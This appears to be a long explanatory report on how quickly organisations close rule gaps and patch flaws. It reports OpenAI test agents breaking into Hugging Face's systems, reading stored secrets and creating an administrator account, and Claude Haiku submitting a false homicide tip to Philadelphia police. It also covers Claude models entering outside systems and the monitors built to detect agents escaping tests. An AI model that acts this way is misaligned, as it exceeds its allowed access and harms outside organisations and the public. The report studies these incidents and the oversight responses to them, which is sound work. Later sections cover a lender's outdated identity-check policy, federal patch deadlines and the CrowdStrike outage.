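The count of 17,613 actions is an imperfect measure of exposure. It covers only what Hugging Face could recover, and the early actions took place on another company's systems before the agents got into Hugging Face's. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that most of the actions failed. A Hugging Face engineer said that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was a simulated run.

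But unlike a declined refund, these failures could still lead to harm, because each agent started from what the previous one had discovered. A long series of failures could end in a success that made many more possible. At the imaginary retailer, by contrast, each overpayment was a separate loss, and the hundredth cost about as much as the first. Grok produced sexualised images about 70 times faster than these agents acted, yet 163 actions an hour was enough to get them into a technology company's internal systems over a weekend. When agents build on one another's work, a count of their actions understates the danger of delay.

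Hugging Face itself stopped the attack on its systems. The attack's last recorded action came more than six days before OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July. If the attack had continued at its average rate until then, the agents would have taken about 24,000 more actions. This is a rough illustration, since they might have run out of things to do.

According to OpenAI's chronology, the first steps to stop the runs came at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after it appeared. OpenAI believed that it had shut down every use of the prototype's family of models by 23 July, but then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

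Hugging Face ran into a different rule gap during its investigation. Its staff wanted AI models to help them analyse the logs, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests. The models' developers would presumably have wanted to allow this use. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days.

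### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's case from the same summer did far less harm but went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 July, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. If the instructions contained no further limits, this was a clear rule gap, because they allowed the agent to fill in a police tip form as an example task.

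CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the tip with other unintended actions on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies.

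The date of the discovery is less certain. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic found the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Detection therefore took at least 62 of the 83 days between the tip and the published report. Confirming the problem, notifying the police and deciding what to do took at most three weeks. A faster approval process would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip.

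Anthropic was already looking for misbehaviour during those months. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) explains that the company began reviewing transcripts, the records of what its agents had done, in July. It started with cybersecurity tests and looked for the most serious incidents first. It later widened the search to milder cases, including tests that deliberately gave an agent internet access. This order is sensible for a company that fears another break-in, but a minor incident can go unreviewed for months.

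There was also a lot of material to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems. In August, staff preparing material for outside investigators came across relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January, which had gone undetected for at least six months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search picked out. The review found no further cases as serious as those four.

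The company considers the actions described in its October report much less severe than those break-ins and says they had minimal effect on the outside world. Mitchell cites a report that the false tip did not seem to divert police resources. However, no one can calculate the exposure because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred.

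### New monitors and conditions for restarting

Both companies have tried to detect problems sooner by having software watch agents as they work. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and tool use, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. If on-call staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In early September, Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says that staff make the decision for now and that engineers are still building a system to end tests when nobody responds.

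The important change is that staff should now pause a run when they are unsure whether to stop it. On 27 June, the staff on call did not see enough reason to stop, so the run continued. The new rule would also have applied on 19 July if the alert at 12:03 had counted as serious. Staff would then have had to pause the tests by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the next entry in OpenAI's chronology.

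OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then paused the tests within the hour, the agents would not have taken the 12,699 actions that noze's daily figures show for 11 to 13 July, or 72 per cent of the total. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the hindsight result is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach.

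Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the classifier doesn't wait for a human decision, the agent can do nothing more before someone reads the alert, but a false alarm needlessly ends a test run.

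After finding the false tip and the related cases, Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will restore access once it confirms that its new tools reliably catch such behaviour. The company says the tools already block every case in its October report. This check is necessary, but it covers only the cases Anthropic knows about, and early success may not last. OpenAI's rebuilt service also stopped the first attempts to get through it.

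The suspension limits what Anthropic can learn about how well Claude handles real tasks, since some of the affected tests use the live internet to measure this. But it also blocks routes that nobody has found yet, which OpenAI's July repair did not. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, once the package service was working again, whereas Anthropic has made its restart depend on evidence that it can catch the behaviour.

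## A lender's identity-check agent: the delay caused by human approval

A US consumer lender's agent kept applying an old rule because the document containing the new one was waiting for someone to approve it. OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out what their test agents were doing before they could change the rules, whereas the lender had already written the rule it wanted. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, who helped deploy the system, describe the case in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026).

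The agent checks the identity of people applying for credit. It directs several other agents, which verify documents, fetch credit records and look up the lender's policy. It then recommends passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring them to a human reviewer. Before the lender introduced the agent, staff and a set of automated rules handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. With the agent, the lender settled about four in five cases the same day. Human reviewers finished the rest within a week.

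The lender required some applicants to pass an extra identity check. The compliance team rewrote the policy to drop this check for anyone whose credit score was above a certain threshold. An automated feed delivered the new document, but a person had to approve it before the agent could use it. In the meantime, the agent kept retrieving the old version, and applicants above the threshold kept going through a check they no longer needed. Internal audit eventually found the error, which neither the agent nor the lender's monitoring had detected.

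### Why the error ran towards too much checking

Sign-off keeps invalid or unapproved documents from affecting real decisions. Without it, a draft uploaded by mistake could apply to every applicant as soon as the feed delivered it. The lender accepted the delay in exchange for this protection.

The agent checked too much, rather than too little, only because this change removed a check. If the compliance team had been adding one, the same delay would have let applicants through without it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes requiring two signatures before a change that gives agents more freedom takes effect, while applying a change that restricts them at once and completing the remaining paperwork afterwards. It argues that refusing by default creates no new security risk. This procedure would have protected the lender if it had been adding a check, but removing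 one would still have had to wait for both signatures.

Extra caution also carried a legal risk, because the lender was putting customers through a procedure that its own policy no longer required. Guda and colleagues say this raised a possible concern under US rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. They add that following a superseded policy, even a stricter one, is a control failure under SOC 2, a standard for auditing companies' internal controls. They report no complaint or penalty.

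The monitoring had little chance of catching the error, because the software checked that the agent had retrieved the latest approved version of the policy, and it had. The auditors found the mistake by comparing the agent's decisions with what the compliance team had decided. The lender knew about the rule gap from the start because its own staff had created it by changing the policy, so nearly all of the patch delay was approval time.

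Guda and colleagues don't say how long the wait lasted or how many applicants it affected. If, for example, 100 people applied each day and one in five scored above the threshold, each day's wait would have caused 20 needless checks. The account also comes from a single deployment, whose internal records are confidential, and it contradicts itself about the sign-off. In one passage, the lender introduces the sign-off as a remedy after the failure, but elsewhere the delay in signing off causes the failure. The second version is more plausible because Guda and colleagues assume, in the remedy they propose, that a document had arrived but nobody had approved it.

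### Giving each policy a start and an end

In the basic procedure for choosing a policy, the software collects the candidates, keeps the approved ones whose dates are valid, and picks the one with the highest version number. A new policy therefore cannot replace the old one until somebody approves it. Until then, the old policy stays in force if it has no end date.

To remedy this, the compliance team gives every policy the dates between which it applies, and the software checks those dates before it considers which version was approved most recently. If a newer version has arrived without approval, the software treats the old one as about to be replaced. It then fails closed by sending the affected cases to a person instead of deciding them under the old version.

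Suppose the old policy ends on 31 May, the new one starts on 1 June, and the approver signs on 5 June. From 1 to 4 June, an applicant with a score above the threshold goes to a reviewer. The agent can handle an applicant below the threshold as usual, because both policies require the extra check. From 5 June, the agent decides both kinds of case under the new policy.

To do this, the software has to know which cases the change affects, and Guda and colleagues don't explain how it would find out. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) offers a method: run the same test cases under the old and new policies and list the decisions that differ. It also separates the date on which a rule becomes known from the date on which it applies. This matters because a company can often announce a change in advance. The period during which approval holds up a rule is then

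period without a usable rule = max(0, approval time − advance notice)

If the compliance team delivers a document ten days before it takes effect and approval takes four days, the approval does not make the update late. Advance notice is the easiest part of the remedy, but it cannot help with an urgent correction.

Good evidence supports enforcing dates in software rather than relying on the model to notice them. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on questions about laws that had since changed. Systems that took the relevant date from the question and retrieved only the law in force on that date did better than every other method, and accuracy fell substantially without the date filter. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that an outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right. Filtering by date consistently reduced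 these errors when the recorded dates were reliable.

Choosing the newest document is not enough, though. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an accident from before it expired. A lender would likewise have to decide whether the application date or the decision date determines which rule applies.

### When several rules change at once

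The remedy moves work from the agent to people, and people have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the standard formula for a review queue:

backlog tomorrow = max(0, backlog today + new work − capacity)

Suppose a lender gets 100 cases a day and normally sends 20 to reviewers, who can finish 25. If one rule change affects 4 of the 80 cases the agent would have handled, the reviewers receive 24 a day and can keep up. If several changes together affect 32 of those cases, the reviewers receive 52 a day and fall behind by 27. After five days the backlog is 135 cases, and a new arrival waits 135 ÷ 25 = 5.4 days, longer than the median case took before the lender had an agent. Once the new documents are approved, the reviewers can clear only 5 backlogged cases a day, so the backlog lasts another 27 days unless the lender sends the held cases back to the agent.

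Guda and colleagues' model of waiting times treats the reviewers' turnaround as fixed and, as they acknowledge, ignores queues. *Queue & AI* (2026) states that a queue is stable only if incoming work requires less human attention than the staff can give. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance and tracking the age of the approval queue. When the load exceeds the maximum, the operator should slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

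Even a short queue can leave the applicant worse off. A customer with good credit might wait up to a week for a reviewer instead of facing one unnecessary check. The wait is worthwhile when the old rule is dangerously lax, but not when it is merely a nuisance. In that case, the lender might do better to keep applying the old rule for a day or two while it gets the document signed.

Approving one document may also take less work than reviewing all the cases it affects. The remedy may help mainly by making the delay hard to ignore, because the lender would notice a growing queue long before an audit found the unsigned document. An automatic reminder when a document reaches its start date unsigned would achieve much of this without holding up any applicants.

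### When the new document is wrong

A faulty document cannot decide any cases until somebody approves it. But uploading it is enough to cast doubt on the old version, so one mistaken upload could send many cases to reviewers even though the existing rule was correct. Entering the wrong end date for the old policy could be worse. If the policy ends a month too early, the software finds no valid policy and sends every case that depends on it to a person.

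The reviewers also need to know which version of the policy to follow. Applying the new one puts an unapproved document into effect by hand, while applying the old one repeats the agent's mistake more slowly. Guda and colleagues prove that their audit procedure certifies a case only when it meets all their conditions, but this does not settle which version to follow, because the proof assumes that the policies are correctly labelled as approved and in force.

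Comparing decisions before approval, as in *VeriWeave Govern*, would catch some bad documents. If the list of changed decisions included applicants with low scores who would now skip the extra check, the approver could see the mistake without spotting it in the wording. This might also speed up approval, but the comparison can only reveal errors that the test cases cover.

If a bad policy gets through anyway, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* recommends republishing the previous text under a new version number, then cancelling any permissions that the system granted under the faulty version. Reactivating the old number instead could restore other permissions that the operator had already cancelled. The lender would also have to revisit the decisions its agent had made in the meantime, which it could identify because the agent logs the policy version it used in each case.

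### Whether the new rule displaces the old one

Once somebody has approved a rule, the agent still has to use it. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well customer-support agents cope when a company's policies change. In each run, an AI system, the builder, read a simulated company's documents and built a support agent. The researchers then changed the documents, and the builder had to update its agent, over six stages in all. Conventional software scored each support ticket by checking whether the agent had left the company's records in the correct state. The full study covered 668 tickets and 15,571 conversations.

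The most useful results come from a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents, most of them irrelevant. Six builders each made agents in six ways. Some agents searched the original documents, while others used notes, prompts or a network of linked facts that the builder had written from those documents. The table gives the percentage of tickets the agents handled correctly.

| How the agent gets its rules | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
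|---|---|---|---|
| Network of linked facts | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Rewritten notes, searched with simple file commands | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Rewritten prompts, no search | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Rewritten notes, searched through an index | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Original documents, searched with simple file commands | 56 | 52 | 45 |
| Original documents, searched through an index | 47 | 41 | 34 |

Devanathan and colleagues compare changed rules with new ones. Agents using the original documents scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower on changed rules than on new ones, while those using rewritten material scored 3 to 7 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to old instructions, which stay beside the current ones in the original documents but are replaced when the material is rewritten. Unchanged rules are arguably a fairer comparison, since the agent has also had those since an earlier stage.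 Rewriting had a smaller advantage there. Compared with their scores on unchanged rules, agents using the original documents scored 7 points lower on changed rules, while the others ranged from 5 points lower to 2 points higher.

Agents seem to make more mistakes as they accumulate outdated versions of rules. An agent that held every rule it needed handled about seven in ten airline tickets correctly, but only about one in three if it also held six or more outdated versions. Rules that change often may be harder to apply, so the outdated versions may not explain the whole difference. Each configuration ran only once, and all the support agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

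In another experiment, the researchers deleted the sentence naming the team responsible for a certain kind of request, so the agent should have left the field alone or passed the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets by sending the request to a team named only in a retired note that was marked as no longer applicable. A lender that lets an old policy expire before its replacement is approved should therefore have ordinary software stop the case rather than rely on the agent to notice the missing rule, because the agent may apply the expired one.

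### Changing a rule in the middle of a task

The builders in *Context2Agent Bench* updated their agents between stages, so every conversation began under the new rules. But an agent that has already started a case may have drawn conclusions from the old policy, such as "this applicant needs the extra check", and replacing the policy does not remove them.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this effect. When the researchers corrected a fact in an agent's memory but left in place a conclusion based on the old one, the agent answered 90.7 per cent of later questions correctly. Removing the conclusion as well raised the figure to 99.6 per cent. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length worked almost as well, which suggests that the outdated content caused the errors. A lender changing its policy would need to find such conclusions in every open case,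 or restart those cases.

Enforcing rules through a separate program avoids much of this difficulty, because the program checks each action regardless of what the agent has in memory. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) added rules to such a program without changing the agents it controlled, and 27 of 30 test cases came out correctly. The other three failed because the program wrongly determined whether an action fell under the rule, not because the rule arrived late. The lender could use such a program to refuse any request for an extra check on an applicant above the threshold, even if the agent still treated the check as necessary.

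An approval can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, October 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, and nobody has withdrawn it, but the payment now needs a senior signature.

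The proposed controller records the facts, evidence, authority and policy version behind each approval. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and the controller assesses the action again. It also makes a last check immediately before the action, leaving no time for another change in between. Restoring the old value does not reinstate the approval, so if the estimate fell back to $4,800, the agent would still need a new decision.

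Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 scripted cases, comparing it with a system that checked each action only once. In 15 cases, a later change invalidated an approval. The controller found all 15, stopping 14 actions before they took effect and reversing one afterwards. The comparison system missed all of them. Only three of the 15 mainly concerned which version of a policy applied. The others involved problems such as missing authority or new evidence.

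These results confirm that the design works as specified, but they don't show how often approvals go stale in practice. The researchers wrote the cases and the rules themselves, used no live agent, and chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that checking the current policy just before each action could catch many of the same problems.

The extra safety also required more human work, because the controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 under the other system. In a real company, those actions would join the same queue as cases waiting for new policies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking people to reapprove too often tires them and encourages blanket permissions, which bring back the original problem.

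The controller limits this burden by reacting only to changes that matter to a given approval. In another test with many irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the selective version cancelled none. But somebody has to list in advance what each approval depends on. If the lender left the credit-score threshold off that list, old approvals would stay in force after the threshold changed.

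## Security patches: the three-day federal deadline and the CrowdStrike update

Attackers look for software flaws and exploit them until they are fixed, whereas nobody was trying to profit from the delay while the lender's new policy waited for a signature. Security specialists have therefore been measuring their own delays for years, and the US government has now ordered its agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. But hurried updates can also do great damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a single faulty file.

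### The life of a software flaw

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its developers meant to prevent, much as a gap in an agent's rules does. When disclosure goes well, a researcher who finds a flaw privately tells the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the program. The maintainer writes a patch, tests it and releases it with a public notice and an identifying number, called a CVE. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch.

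Exploitation, the use of the flaw in a real attack, can begin at any point. Attackers sometimes find a flaw before any researcher does. They can also wait for the patch and compare the new version of the program with the old one to work out what the maintainer fixed. A patch therefore protects the organisations that install it, but it also helps attackers work out how to attack those that haven't.

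The patch delay here is the time maintainers take to write the patch plus the time users take to install it. The imaginary retailer writes its own refund instructions, so it controls both. A company that relies on somebody else's software can only speed up the installation or stop using the software until the patch is in place.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, tracks the mean time to exploit, which is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. In 2018 the figure was 63 days. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives Google's figure for 2024 as minus 1 day, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the latest estimate, from Mandiant's 2025 investigations, at minus 7 days, meaning that the first known attack came an average of a week before the patch.

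A negative time means that attacks began before the patch existed. Suppose attackers start using three flaws 2, 4 and 6 days after their patches come out, and a fourth flaw 40 days before its patch. The mean is

(2 + 4 + 6 − 40) ÷ 4 = −7 days

although users had at least two days to patch three of the four. A mean of minus 7 therefore doesn't show that attackers usually arrive a week early, because a few flaws with a long secret history can pull the average down a long way.

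The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, puts the publicly exploited share at about 1 per cent. Even when a flaw is exploited, the first attack doesn't reach every organisation. Attackers who hold a secret flaw have a reason to use it sparingly, since each use risks revealing it, so an organisation that patches promptly can still be ahead of most of the attacks.

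Defenders may have little time to patch. *CISA BOD 26-04* (Petrunov, 2026) cites a finding that, among flaws with a publicly available exploit, attackers used 28.3 per cent within 24 hours of disclosure. The finding comes from Action1, which published the article and sells patching software, so it has an interest in making patching seem urgent. The figure also excludes flaws without a public exploit.

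Organisations install patches much more slowly than that. The usual figures come from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* and cover the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, according to CISA's summary of Verizon's findings, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

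A median for all the flaws could not be calculated until half were fixed, and three-quarters were still open. The 43-day median therefore presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If so, the typical delay is longer than 43 days.

The two averages describe different sets of flaws, and one is a mean while the other is a median, so subtracting one from the other does not show that attackers have a 50-day lead. Together they suggest that installing patches faster could prevent many later attacks but not the earliest ones.

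Security teams can fix more flaws each year and still fix a smaller share of them if the number of flaws grows faster. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), which Verizon's report cites, describes a rise in remediation events from 73 million to 473 million, or about 6.5 times as many. Qualys sells tools for this work too.

### Deadlines for the maintainer

A researcher who reports a flaw privately has little power over a maintainer who ignores the report, so researchers usually set a date on which they will publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* gives the customary period as 90 days. It also describes a 2015 dispute in which Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" after Google kept to its deadline and disclosed a Microsoft flaw before Microsoft had patched it.

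Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, and it has decided to shorten the 90-day deadline for disclosing them. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and all others after 45, or as soon as a patch comes out if that is earlier. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days, which can be extended by another 7. The new deadlines apply only to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and the 90-day deadline still covers earlier reports.

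After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install it. If Anthropic reported a serious flaw on 4 January 2027 and the maintainer released a patch on 20 January, the details would come out on about 19 February. An organisation that took 43 days to install the patch, Verizon's median, would finish on 4 March, about 13 days after attackers could read how the flaw works. Anthropic can extend the wait when a patch is unusually hard to install.

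The argument for a shorter period of secrecy is that if one AI model can find a flaw, somebody else's probably can too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. The argument against it is that maintainers are already struggling to keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12 per cent. That share will rise, since many reports were recent and patches take time, but it suggests that a strict 30-day limit would make many flaws public before they were patched.

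Anthropic says human review also limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it is holding back many confirmed ones because it lacks the capacity to report them. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent of that group as real. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without this independent check, which got them out sooner but left the maintainers to weed out any false alarms. Anthropic promises in its policy to agree on a sustainable pace before sending one project a large number of reports, which should somewhat limit how many of the shorter deadlines start at once.

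### The directive's four questions

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, addresses the users' part of the delay. It is a binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must obey. In it, CISA warns that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Discussing Mandiant's evidence for 2025, Kutscher wrote that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures, and did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. But exploited flaws were already the most common way in, accounting for 32 per cent of intrusions, so the case for faster patching doesn't depend on AI alone.

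The deadline for each flaw depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the affected system, or only partial control?

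Each question has two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations. CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces all of them in its guide *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. In the table, "triage" means the agency must also examine the machine for signs of a break-in within the three days.

| | Total control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Partial control, not automatable |
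|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploited, publicly exposed | 3 days + triage | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 14 days |
| Known exploited, not exposed | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not known exploited, publicly exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not known exploited, not exposed | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade |

Several summaries of the directive get these combinations wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) assigns a three-day deadline and triage to every known exploited flaw that gives total control, but the table allows 14 days if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. Cybersecurity Dive describes longer deadlines for all flaws that attackers are not yet using, but an automatable flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine gets three days even if nobody has exploited it. This is the only case where the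 shortest deadline can come before the first known attack.

Deadlines under the old rules depended less on the particular machine. Petrunov explains that one earlier directive gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones, while another generally gave two weeks for newer entries in the catalogue. Now the same flaw can have a three-day deadline on a public web server and a 14-day deadline on an internal one. CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions, so an agency only has to determine whether each of its machines is exposed. That is still a lot of work for an agency that doesn't know exactly which machines it has.

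CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1 per cent of the flaws fell into the three-day class, and 60 per cent could wait until the next upgrade. CISA argues that putting off the second group will free enough time to patch the first group quickly. However, one agency is weak evidence for the whole government. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

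### What an agency can do in three days

The deadlines run in calendar days, so the patch for a flaw that enters the catalogue on a Friday can be due on Monday. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls them shorter than those of most mature companies. Carpenter expects particular trouble in organisations where a committee called a change advisory board must first approve changes to computer systems. If the board met once a week, a patch ready at a random time would wait an average of three and a half days for the meeting, longer than the three-day deadline. An agency with such a board would need a way to approve urgent patches between meetings.

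Cybersecurity Dive points out that vendors can take more than three days to write a patch, in which case an agency may have to disconnect a system it depends on. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) says the directive counts isolating a machine, uninstalling the software or otherwise removing the danger as remediation. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, likewise lists disabling the affected software or taking the system off the internet as alternatives to a patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, is more cautious. It says CISA's guidance treats patching as the default and tells agencies to ask about difficult cases, and it calls the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

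Taking a machine off the internet can also change its deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the deadlines move as the facts change. According to the table, disconnection extends the deadline from three days to 14 for a known exploited flaw that gives total control but cannot be automated, and from three days to 60 for an automatable flaw that gives total control but that nobody has yet exploited. The deadline remains three days if the flaw is known to be exploited, can be automated and gives total control. An intruder already inside the agency's network could still use such a flaw to spread automatically, so the agency would also have to isolate the machine from the rest of the network.

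An agency that shuts down a vulnerable service loses the use of it, but can spend longer on the patch without leaving the flaw open. xAI did not pause Grok's image edits in this way in December 2025.

Patching a flaw does not remove an attacker who has already used it. An intruder may have stolen passwords or created a new account, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026, and these still work after the patch. The triage requirement is meant to find such traces. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance gives staff two hours from the flaw's entry in the catalogue to identify which cases need triage. By the end of the first day, they should have saved evidence from the machines' memory, applied critical patches and begun containing any intrusion. They analyse the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third. The order matters because restarting a computer to install a patch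 can erase its memory, so a team that patches first may never learn whether anyone broke in.

Agencies had until August to update their procedures and must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there are no compliance figures yet. CISA plans to review the deadlines every year and may shorten them. FedRAMP, the government's certification programme for cloud services, had intended to make its own new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but concluded from the directive that CISA would not accept such slow adoption. CISA was already demanding similar speed in individual cases. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order concerning PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, with a deadline two days later.

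Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications even faster, within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. It advises organisations to install patches automatically wherever they can accept the risk of an outage, and says of manual approval that "delay is now the primary risk". CrowdStrike's customers had, in effect, already followed that advice for one type of update.

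### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company sent a new detection file to Windows machines running Falcon, and they began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed, according to Microsoft's estimate. This was less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

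CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a mismatch between the detection file, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing item, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed. Because that part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

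CrowdStrike's automatic checker for these files also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 items, so it passed the file. Staff had tested the general design in March, and several files based on it had worked since. The company relied on those results and on the checker, and did not first try the new file on a small group of customers' machines.

CrowdStrike did take that precaution with new versions of Falcon itself. It tested them for longer, and customers could stay one or two versions behind so that any faults would show up on other machines first. Detection files bypassed that choice and went to every machine that was online, so many customers who had deliberately chosen an older version of Falcon still received the faulty file. CrowdStrike wanted these files to go out quickly because attackers change their methods constantly, and a file describing a new method can't protect a machine until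 it arrives. It also treated the files as data for an existing program, which seemed less dangerous than new code.

The same reasoning can mislead people who edit an AI agent's prompts and policy documents, which are also only text. The program that reads the text may respond in a way the text's author did not expect, as with the added rule that misdirected billing tickets in Nowicki's tutorial.

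### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. A computer that already had the file would crash, restart, load the file again and crash again, usually before it could connect to CrowdStrike and download the corrected version. Some computers managed to download it after repeated restarts. For many of the others, someone had to start Windows in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too.

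CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. The faulty update was live for 78 minutes, but most of the recovery took up to ten days. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering ChatGPT model in 2025 went more smoothly because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so users had nothing to repair once engineers had restored the previous version.

An agent's operator can usually restore an old prompt centrally too, but that doesn't bring back records the agent deleted or money it sent while running a hurried patch.

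### How staged rollout limits the damage

After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged rollout for its detection files and let customers control when they receive them. It also corrected the checker, made Falcon verify that an item exists before reading it, expanded its tests and hired two outside firms to review its code. The changes to the checker and Falcon address the July 2024 fault, and staged rollout can also catch unforeseen faults.

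The benefit of a staged release depends on how long each stage lasts. In a hypothetical case, CrowdStrike sends the file to 1 per cent of the machines, then to 10 per cent, then to all of them, and still needs 78 minutes to notice the fault and withdraw the file. The affected machines are assumed to be spread evenly among the stages.

| Wait between stages | Stage reached after 78 minutes | Machines affected | Time to reach everyone if the file is good |
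|---|---|---|---|
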